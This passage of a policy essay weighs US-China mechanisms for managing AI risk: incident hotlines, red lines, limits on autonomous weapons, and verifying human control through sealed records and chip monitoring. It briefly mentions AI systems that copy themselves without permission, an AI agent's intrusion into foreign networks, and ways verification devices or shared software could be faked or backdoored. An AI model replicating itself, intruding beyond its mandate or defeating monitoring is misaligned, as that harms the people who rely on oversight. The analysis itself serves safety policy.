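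The International Committee of the Red Cross proposes a more useful division. It would ban autonomous weapons that directly target people or have effects users can't predict, and restrict the rest, so a ship's missile defences could still be allowed. But the Geneva talks cover only weapons, and Shoker and colleagues observed in 2023 that this excludes generative AI, which isn't obviously a weapon but can still influence a conflict. A treaty from those talks wouldn't cover the chatbot that misidentified the Chinese cargo.

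### The call for red lines

In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, and over 70 organisations asked governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel peace laureate, announced the appeal at the UN in New York. Its examples of possible red lines include giving AI control of nuclear weapons, using it for mass surveillance, and releasing systems that can copy themselves without human permission.

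The signatories deliberately left the final list to governments, which made it easier for people who disagree about AI to sign. It also left the difficult work of defining the limits undone. For example, governments would need to decide whether a ban on systems that "copy themselves" covers company software that automatically starts extra copies of an agent when demand is high. For autonomous weapons, the Geneva timetable already makes the deadline nearly impossible to meet.

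### Rules for ships and for machines

Rules of conduct are a milder limit. Each side keeps its weapons but agrees on how to behave when they come near the other side's.

American and Soviet warships used to harass each other regularly. In May 1967 the destroyer USS Walker collided with Soviet ships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. The two navies negotiated the Incidents at Sea agreement, which their governments signed in Moscow in May 1972. Under the agreement, ships must stay well clear of each other and signal their intentions with agreed codes. They may not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at a passing ship, or shine searchlights on its bridge. Each side also gives notice, normally three to five days ahead, of activities that endanger ships or aircraft, and officers review problems once a year.

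The Soviet side wanted fixed minimum distances between ships, but the American side refused, so the agreement relies on captains' judgement. By most accounts dangerous encounters became less common, although better relations in the early 1970s may explain part of the improvement. The rules didn't prevent deliberate confrontations. In February 1988 two Soviet ships bumped two American ones in the Black Sea. The Soviet Union claimed those waters as its own, and the agreement, written for the high seas, arguably didn't apply there.

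Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a counterpart for machines in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report for the Center for a New American Security. Their "international autonomous incidents agreement" would set rules for how autonomous ships, aircraft and vehicles behave near another country's forces. They also suggested marking autonomous systems so others can recognise them, and keeping them out of some areas.

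An autonomous boat can't rely on a captain's judgement, so its rules would need numbers that the 1972 agreement left out. The two sides might agree that it must stay 500 metres from a crewed ship, turn away if a ship approaches, and never fire first. The boat would follow such rules more consistently than a tired captain, but the other side could exploit them. If every American boat turns away at 500 metres, a Chinese captain can force the whole fleet out of a shipping lane by sailing straight at it. Giving the boats a right to hold their course in some situations, as ordinary navigation rules do, would reduce the problem.

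The same idea could work for AI agents on networks. An agent that crosses into a foreign network could carry a signed label with its operator's name and telephone number, and it could have instructions to stop if it enters the systems of a hospital, power station or bank. With such a label, investigators in Chengdu would have known whom to call. Spies wouldn't use honest labels, but companies running legitimate tests would have little reason to refuse them.

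American and Chinese forces have had agreed rules for encounters at sea since 2014 and in the air since 2015. The many risky intercepts of American aircraft that followed suggest that these rules don't restrain a government that wants an encounter to feel dangerous. Rules may work better for a runaway boat or AI agent, because its owner usually wants it to stop.

### Why outsiders can't see human control

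Ships' crews can largely check compliance with the 1972 agreement themselves, since a captain can see where the other ship's guns are pointing. A promise of human control is much harder to check. Verification, or checking that another party keeps a commitment, normally depends on something visible, and a missile battery looks the same whether a person or a program gives the order to fire.

Inspections would be of limited help. Inspectors could examine the software and confirm that it waits for an officer's approval, but an engineer could remove that step after they left, or an officer could leave the system in automatic mode throughout a war. The inspectors would also learn how the battery identifies targets, which would help their own country defeat it. The log would show the same entry whether an officer thought carefully before agreeing or approved every recommendation within a second.

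Outsiders can still gather indirect evidence. Published doctrine shows what an army tells its own officers, and a manual that praises removing people from decisions would be hard to reconcile with a promise to keep them involved. Exercises show more than doctrine does. If Chinese observers watched an American unit rehearse a strike, they could see whether officers had time to question the computer's advice and whether they ever rejected it. A state could script an exercise for observers, but repeated exercises with different crews are harder to fake than a manual.

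Large computing sites are the easiest to find. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips, and the buildings that house them need large power lines and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. Finding these sites helps to check a limit on building very powerful models, but it doesn't show how an army uses a finished model, which may run on a few computers in a truck.

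### Chips, logs and sealed records

Most technical proposals for verifying AI agreements deal with these large sites. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposes a system for checking how developers train models. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was training. The developer would keep a record of the training, and inspectors would rerun small parts of the training from that record to check that it produces those snapshots. Governments would also have to track who owns the chips, since otherwise a developer could secretly train a model on unmonitored ones.

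*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) examines ten ways to detect unauthorised AI training or data centres. A state can use some of these, such as satellite images, electricity data and informants, without its rival's permission. Others require access to buildings or changes to the chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification that are largely independent, so if one fails, another may still detect a violation. The layers combine security features in chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and measures that rely on people, such as protection for whistleblowers.

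The 2025 paper also says that much of the equipment doesn't exist yet or hasn't faced serious attempts to defeat it. The paper covers AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips. Checking the Shenzhen understanding would require evidence about the moment when someone decides to fire, which none of these systems is designed to provide.

An older proposal, made by Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann in 2013, comes closer. A weapon would save a sealed record of each attack, including what the operator saw and commanded. The military would keep the record but immediately deposit its hash, a short code calculated from the record, with an international body. If anyone later changed even one character of the record, the code would no longer match. Inspectors could then ask for selected records and check that nobody had rewritten them.

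Inspectors wouldn't need to see every record. If 2% of the attacks lacked human approval and inspectors picked 50 records at random, they would have about a 64% chance of finding at least one violation:

1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 0.64

With 150 records, the chance rises to about 95%. This assumes that the records are accurate when the weapon creates them. A state could cheat by having software press the approval button or by leaving some attacks out of the records. Omitting a missile strike would be risky because the victim would usually know about the attack and could ask for its record, but the risk is much lower for cyberattacks that nobody has noticed.

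### Biological weapons and missiles

The Biological Weapons Convention is the standard example of the danger of relying on promises that no one can check. It opened for signature in 1972 and bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government signed and then secretly expanded its programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people, many in institutes that claimed to do civilian research.

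In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and American officials suspected the truth but couldn't prove it. A defector revealed the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme in 1989, but Russia acknowledged the military's role in the outbreak only in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

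In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of December 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. They exchanged lists of missiles and sites, and each side watched the other destroy its missiles, 2,692 in all by 1991. Inspectors from each country also lived beside a missile factory in the other for up to 13 years. The factory at Votkinsk in Russia still built a permitted missile with a first stage similar to that of a banned one, so American inspectors measured what came out of the gate and could X-ray some containers.

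AI has no such gate. A permitted system that waits for human approval and a banned one that doesn't may have the same size, weight and heat, and differ by one line of code. Biological research poses a similar problem, because the same equipment can make a vaccine or a weapon.

The missile treaty didn't last either. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of violating it with a new cruise missile and withdrew in 2019. Russia denied the violation. By American accounts, Russia began testing the missile years after the treaty's inspections ended in 2001. The timing fits the view that inspections discourage cheating, although Russia's interests had also changed by then.

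### Promises that nobody can check

One argument for limits without verification is that states have their own reasons to keep them. Neither Xi nor Trump wants a computer program to start a nuclear war by mistake, and neither gains much from letting one decide whether to launch. China can therefore keep the Lima promise without checking on the United States. A public promise also gives a Chinese colonel or an American engineer something to cite when a superior proposes an automatic system. The Biological Weapons Convention helped in this way despite the Soviet violation. The great majority of its members have no known weapons programme, and a government that wants one has to hide it from its own scientists as well as from other countries.

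Good verification could also take years to develop, and in the meantime armies would build automated systems and come to depend on them. Shoker and colleagues point to a French military ethics committee that advised continuing research on autonomous weapons, partly to counter an enemy's. A promise made before both sides have such weapons is probably easier to keep than one that requires giving them up.

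Opponents answer that a limit nobody verifies favours the side that cheats. If American commanders wait two minutes for approval and Chinese ones secretly don't, Chinese forces can act two minutes sooner in every exchange, and the United States may not find out why until after a defeat. Suspicion can do nearly as much harm as cheating. An American general who believes that China has removed its officers from the decision has a reason to remove his own, even if he is wrong. Agreeing to the limit may also reassure politicians enough that they stop paying for better safeguards.

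The strength of this objection depends on what a state would gain by cheating. A state gains almost nothing by breaking the Lima promise and risks a catastrophe, so the promise is worth having even without inspectors. Secretly allowing a cyber defence agent to strike back at machine speed could bring a large advantage, and the other side might never notice. Neither military is likely to rely on a limit on such strikes without sealed records or some other evidence that the other side is complying. Bessent's phrase "major military actions" could include both cases, which is a good reason to write the nuclear and cyber parts of the understanding as separate promises.

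## Which mechanisms rival states can agree on and keep

Suppose that a month after the Chengdu break-in, American and Chinese officials meet to prevent a repeat. One of them suggests exchanging the telephone numbers of duty officers, and another suggests banning AI agents that attack computer networks. They could finish the first job before lunch. The second might take years, and each side would still suspect the other of cheating. Six questions help to predict how a proposal will fare:

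1. Does it keep secrets safe? A telephone number reveals almost nothing, but a warning about an unrepaired flaw can show the rival how to exploit it.
2. Do both sides gain? If only one does, the other will probably ask for something in return, such as chips or lower tariffs.
3. Does it leave the race alone? The side that is behind won't want a freeze that keeps it there, and the leader has little reason to stop.
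4. Can the other side see a breach? An unanswered call is obvious, but a hidden change to a missile battery's software isn't.
5. Can existing agencies run it? A promise to send notices within two hours means little if nobody works at night.
6. Does it survive a political quarrel? In 2022 China cancelled several military talks over one American politician's visit to Taiwan.

The first three questions mostly affect whether governments sign an agreement, and the rest affect whether it still works a few years later.

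### Easy and demanding versions

The table applies these questions to an easy and a demanding version of each mechanism, ordered from most to least feasible. "Yes" is always the favourable answer. The table omits domestic reporting laws because neither government needs the other's consent to pass one.

| Version | Secrets safe? | Both gain? | Race left alone? | Breach visible? | Agencies ready? | Survives a quarrel? |
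|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards: shared terms for incidents | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Incident notices: a contact list with test calls | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Limits: a human decision on any use of nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Risk alerts: advance notice of large exercises with AI agents | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
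| Crisis communication: a line with staff day and night | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Incident notices: a duty to notify within hours | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |
| Standards: shared tests of dangerous capabilities | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Risk alerts: warnings about unrepaired flaws | No | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| Crisis communication: a pause in automated counterattacks | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No |
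| Limits: restrictions on all autonomous weapons | No | Partly | No | No | Partly | No |

Every easy version of these mechanisms ranks above every demanding one, so how much rivals attempt at first matters more than whether they start with a hotline or with standards.

Shared terms rank first because the work is routine and already under way. American and Chinese engineers sit on the same ISO committee, which has published a common AI vocabulary. A contact list ranks slightly lower because it depends on someone answering the calls, and Beijing has a poor record of answering during a crisis.

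The nuclear promise ranks third, even though nobody can check it, because neither side gains from breaking it. China accepted it in Lima in 2024 despite its long-standing resistance to nuclear arms talks. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* notes that official talks on nuclear arms had stalled by then. This suggests that rival states can agree on a narrow promise even when wider negotiations have stalled.

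Several of these judgements are open to dispute. The "yes" on whether advance notice survives a quarrel is based on the American-Soviet agreement on missile launches, and China has never signed such an agreement with the United States. A Chinese general who thinks hotlines encourage American patrols would answer "no" on whether both sides gain from a crisis line, and would probably rank the line below a duty to notify. An American intelligence officer might object that a duty to notify reveals too much about what American agents can do.

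Adding up the answers would also be a mistake, because one "no" can outweigh five favourable answers. For example, if a warning gives an enemy a usable weapon, it hardly matters that the warning does not affect the AI race.

The most feasible mechanism may not be the most useful. A contact list would have given officials in Chengdu a number to call, but a duty to notify would have required Washington to call them. That would have helped more if the officials had already decided that the break-in was an attack. The governments should therefore start preparing a duty to notify while they exchange contact numbers.

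### What technical cooperation can give away

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) identifies four risks when rivals cooperate on AI safety research. The work might make AI systems everywhere more capable, including in dangerous ways. It might help the rival catch up. It might expose secrets, such as the weak points of a country's digital infrastructure. And it might give a partner the chance to commit sabotage, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

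They then assess four areas of work against these risks, and judge that rivals could cooperate more easily on protocols and verification research than on evaluations and shared infrastructure, such as computing clusters.

Protocols are written procedures and definitions, which mostly record what both sides already know. For instance, an agreed definition of an "AI incident" could let two countries' monitoring systems work together without either country revealing how its models work. This is a reason to put shared terms at the top of the table.

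Evaluations carry more risk because a good test often includes a way of getting the best performance out of a model. Researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers on many tasks, and some developers now build that instruction into their systems. An American laboratory that shared its best method for testing hacking skill might therefore help a Chinese laboratory build a model that is better at hacking. Even a score can help, because a developer can use it to see whether a dangerous skill is improving. Bucknall and colleagues suggest starting with less sensitive subjects, such as whether a model produces false or biased content.

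Verification is one of the easier areas, even though limits on AI weapons are hard to check, because the study is about research into methods of checking. Two governments can develop a method together long before either lets the other use it on a secret system. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare their instruments. That helped bring a treaty limiting the size of such tests into force in 1990, sixteen years after the two governments signed it.

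Bucknall and colleagues also cite the Open Skies Treaty, which let members photograph each other's territory from the air, but only with sensors whose resolution they had agreed on in advance. An AI monitoring device could similarly report how much computing power a site had used and nothing about the model. One side might still secretly build in a way to fake the reading. The study suggests developing such tools in public and paying outsiders to find faults.

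These expert judgements about risk aren't based on experiments, and the study doesn't measure the benefits of cooperation. American and Chinese researchers already collaborate with each other more than researchers from any other pair of countries do, according to Bucknall and colleagues. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest foreign source of co-authors for American researchers, although most American papers in the field have no foreign author.

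### Agencies that can test and agencies that can decide

Researchers can cooperate without much help from their governments, but officials have to be involved for notices and tests to lead to action. Asia Society argues that both countries have an "expertise-authority gap", in which the people who know how to test frontier models are not the ones who can decide what happens to the models.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has most of the American government's expertise in testing AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI let it evaluate their models, but they do so voluntarily and the centre can't block a release. Its political position is also weak. In April 2026 the White House removed its new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told the centre to pause publishing its evaluations.

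That month an executive order set up a classified process for deciding which models have advanced cyber capabilities. It encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days' access before release. The secrecy makes sense domestically, but Washington can't easily agree with Beijing on a threshold it refuses to reveal.

The China AI Safety and Development Association doesn't test models, though several of its members do. One of them, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has been on an American trade blacklist since 2025, so inviting it to a joint test would be awkward. China's foreign ministry can speak for the country abroad, but it can't give orders to the security services, the industry ministry or the army.

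If the American centre and a Shanghai laboratory found that an open Chinese model could guide a beginner through an attack on a water treatment plant, neither could order the developer to withdraw the model. Each would have to persuade another part of its own government to act, and the two governments might reach different decisions weeks apart.

Asia Society warns that without capable agencies, an agreement between leaders creates "a channel rather than a process". It concedes that mistrust and competition remain fundamental. Governments can build offices quickly when their leaders want them. The United States and the Soviet Union opened the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in 1988, within about seven months of agreeing to them. A lack of capable agencies is therefore more likely to delay a mechanism than to prevent it from ever working.

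Asia Society and Bucknall and colleagues seem to disagree about where to start. Asia Society thinks weapons of mass destruction may be the easiest subject for early technical exchange, because neither the United States nor China wants AI to help criminals or smaller states obtain them. Bucknall and colleagues warn that tests in this area can expose national security secrets. The two views are compatible if the governments exchange safeguards rather than test questions. The US nuclear security agency and Anthropic have built a filter that detects dangerous nuclear requests, and other American developers are already learning the method. Beijing would probably learn less from a general description of such a filter than from the classified tests.

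### What has to come first

Some mechanisms work only if others already exist. A duty to notify needs domestic reporting laws and an agreed threshold. The threshold needs shared terms, because a duty to report "unauthorised access" means little if the Americans count failed attempts and the Chinese don't. A limit on dangerous capabilities needs shared tests.

Small failures also add up. Suppose that a company discovers that its agents have caused an incident on the first day in 60% of cases, that it reports promptly in 70% of those, that officials in Washington approve a message in 70% of the remaining cases, and that Beijing reads and believes it in 70% of the cases after that. The chance that a notice works on the first day is then about 21%:

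0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.21

If Beijing read and believed every message, the chance would rise only to about 29%. If companies instead discovered 90% of incidents on the first day, it would rise to about 31%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a better telephone line may help less than better monitoring inside American companies, which Washington could require without Beijing's agreement.

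Governments can begin a step before they have finished all the earlier ones. They can send voluntary notices about the incidents they happen to learn of, and make notices compulsory once reporting laws are in place.

### How much further the September agreement can go

Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows, mainly because of competition. He still thinks talks can help each government understand the risks of advanced AI.

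Others see more room for agreement. Melanie Sisson of Brookings didn't expect a breakthrough in November but told VOA that even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University wants each country to explain how it sees the dangers and what it can do about them within its own system, a conversation he calls "the low-hanging fruit". Triolo thinks an incident channel could stay useful even when relations are tense.

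Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, says in the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026) that a hotline's value depends on who staffs it and how much each government prioritises it. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes "aggressive action together" very difficult.

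These experts disagree less than they seem to. McGuire is talking mainly about what the two presidents can agree on, while the others are talking mostly about what officials can do with a small agreement once they have it. McGuire could be right about the demanding mechanisms in the table, and the others about the easy ones.

The November understanding on military decisions goes beyond the September agreement, but without a published text it can't settle whether McGuire's view is right. A joint definition of a reportable incident would be stronger evidence against that view, as would a prompt notice about an incident that embarrassed the sender.

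### Trump's change of tone

Trump posted on 24 September about leaving super intelligence where it was, and claimed that China agreed. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the US Department of Justice. According to NDTV Profit's *Trump Says US, China Want To Leave AI Exactly Where It Is*, he had said the department would watch the industry and intervene if necessary, instead of broad new rules. The US and China announced their incident channel a day after the post.

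On 20 November Trump told reporters that the problem with super intelligence was that "it may be too super", and that he and Xi would therefore set up joint guardrails. KJZZ calls this a new move for Trump, who had insisted that regulation would help China win. It also reports that growing technology outages in the United States had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. Trump may have become more worried about AI, or wanted something to announce after a trip with few concrete results.

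The two statements conflict less if Trump was talking about regulating American companies in September and about agreements between governments in November. Neither the incident channel nor a promise to involve humans in major military operations requires a laboratory to slow down. Trump has so far accepted mechanisms that don't slow the race, as one would expect from the table. If his joint guardrails delay the release of even one American model, that will be an important change in his position.

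Trump's statements are a poor guide to what follows. His refusal in September came a day before an agreement, so his November announcement could easily lead to nothing.

### Export controls during the talks

The dispute over chips is the biggest political test. On 16 November the US Commerce Department announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies based in the United States. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen.

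China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures. The foreign ministry called the rule a typical case of economic coercion, according to a CNN report in Japanese. Chinese officials could reasonably ask why they should share information about AI accidents with a government that is trying to hold back Chinese AI.

The choice of negotiator makes this harder. Bessent leads the American side of the AI dialogue, but Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that his Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the chip rule. Bessent says the understanding on military AI has nothing to do with competition. He has a point, because China doesn't need American chips to agree that a person should decide whether to start a war. But Chinese negotiators may find it hard to trust his notices while opposing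 his restrictions.

Some Americans have the opposite worry, that China will use safety talks to gain access to technology. Chinese researchers argue that they can't assess a model's safety without access to it, and Asia Society notes that people in Washington can easily read this as pressure for access to American technology. China wants fewer controls. In NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, says China needs to stop the "spiral" of new ones and should negotiate with the friendlier members of Trump's team.

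The evidence that Beijing has used the AI dialogue for this purpose is weak. In September the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said export controls for national security were "off the table", and China's list of summit results didn't mention them. Kyle Chan of Brookings finds this silence strange, because Xi regularly raised the controls with Biden. He attributes it to China's growing confidence in its own chips, in The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026). The research firm TrendForce expects foreign suppliers' share of China's AI server market to fall from 34% in 2025 to 21% in 2026.

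China might still gain something without asking for it in the dialogue, because a president who wants a friendly summit may delay restrictions himself. American media reported that Trump had put off tougher chip limits, and he told reporters before the Shenzhen trip that he didn't think "you want to insult China just before you get there". The new rule came out that same day, though, so the effect has limits.

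The dialogue has survived the dispute for only a few weeks so far. CNN reports that Democrats, who will control both houses of Congress from January, want tighter technology controls. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts see the chip curbs, an unfinished tariff deal and the political shift in Washington as threats to the détente.

The two governments could protect the incident channel by assigning it to officials who don't negotiate trade, and by agreeing not to suspend it over chip disputes. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, says in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that farm trade is easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that easy agreements can build trust. The same reasoning supports agreeing on a contact list, though politicians can more easily present soybean sales as a success.

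### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan have kept a modest nuclear agreement through a limited war in 1999 and a long military stand-off in 2001 and 2002. In December 1988 they promised not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they have exchanged lists of those sites every 1 January since 1992.

In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and in May the two countries fought for four days with aircraft, missiles and drones. They still exchanged their lists on 1 January 2026, for the 35th year running.

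The exchange does well on all six questions. It reveals little, because satellites can already find most large nuclear sites. Both countries benefit if nobody bombs a reactor, and neither has to build fewer weapons. A missed exchange would be obvious because the date is fixed. A few diplomats can do the work, and no politician needs to defend it in public.

The accuracy of the lists is harder to check, and each side reportedly suspected the other of leaving out a facility in the first exchange. The exchange also doesn't prove that the promise prevented an attack, since both countries already had strong reasons not to spread radiation across a shared border. But it shows that rivals can keep up a routine after fighting each other.

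India suspended a more valuable agreement, the Indus Waters Treaty of 1960, the day after the killings in Kashmir. The treaty divides the rivers that both countries use, and it had survived several wars. India probably suspended it because withholding cooperation on water hurts Pakistan, while withholding a list of nuclear sites would hurt almost nobody. If an AI agreement gives China access to chips or valuable test methods, the United States will be tempted to suspend it in a dispute, whereas withholding a contact list would be a much weaker punishment.

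India and Pakistan also show why a duty to notify ranks lower. On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile, which landed more than 100 kilometres inside Pakistan and killed nobody. Pakistan's army described the incident publicly the next day, but India admitted the mistake only on 11 March. The two countries had agreements about ballistic missile tests and nuclear weapons accidents, but neither agreement clearly covered this missile. That gap is another reason to base an AI threshold on unauthorised entry into the other country's networks, whatever the software.

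Washington and Beijing could copy the fixed date by exchanging contact names and any changes to their definitions each January. Naming categories that both sides want agents to avoid, such as hospitals and power stations, would be safer than closely copying the list of sites. An attacker would learn much more from a list of hospital network addresses than from a map showing a reactor that anyone can photograph.

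### The declaration by the United States, China and Russia

In the Shenzhen declaration, China, Russia and the United States say that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promise a dialogue on nuclear risks (full text in Global Times, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, 2026). None of the declaration's four points concerns AI.

The five established nuclear powers had already used that sentence in The White House's *P5 Statement on Preventing Nuclear War and Avoiding Arms Races* (2022). Russia invaded Ukraine seven weeks later, and Putin soon put his nuclear forces on higher alert. No nuclear war followed, but the sentence probably did little to prevent one. It commits governments to so little that they can sign it while preparing for a conventional war.

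The new declaration also avoids most of the hard questions. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), it sets no timetable for the nuclear dialogue and doesn't mention the arms reduction talks Trump has long wanted. Putin said nobody would be forced to comply. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group, welcomed the sentence about nuclear war but called for action on disarmament.

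China has consistently rejected three-way arms reductions. Daily Sabah's *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'* puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads, against more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia, so equal cuts would leave it far behind. China could see a freeze on frontier AI models in much the same way while American companies are ahead. That supports placing any measure that slows the AI race near the bottom of the table.

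Xi did ask for some easier measures. City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration*, a Chinese account, reports that he urged regular high-level exchanges, open channels and mechanisms to prevent and manage crises. A test call on the AI incident channel would be a simple way to find out how serious he was.

Bringing Russia into that channel at the start would be unwise. Adding a third country would increase the number of relationships to manage from one to three, and a notice that the United States is willing to send to China may contain facts it doesn't want Russia to have. Russia could also learn which Chinese and American networks had just failed. The two governments could later invite Russia to adopt the shared terms, which contain no information about particular incidents.
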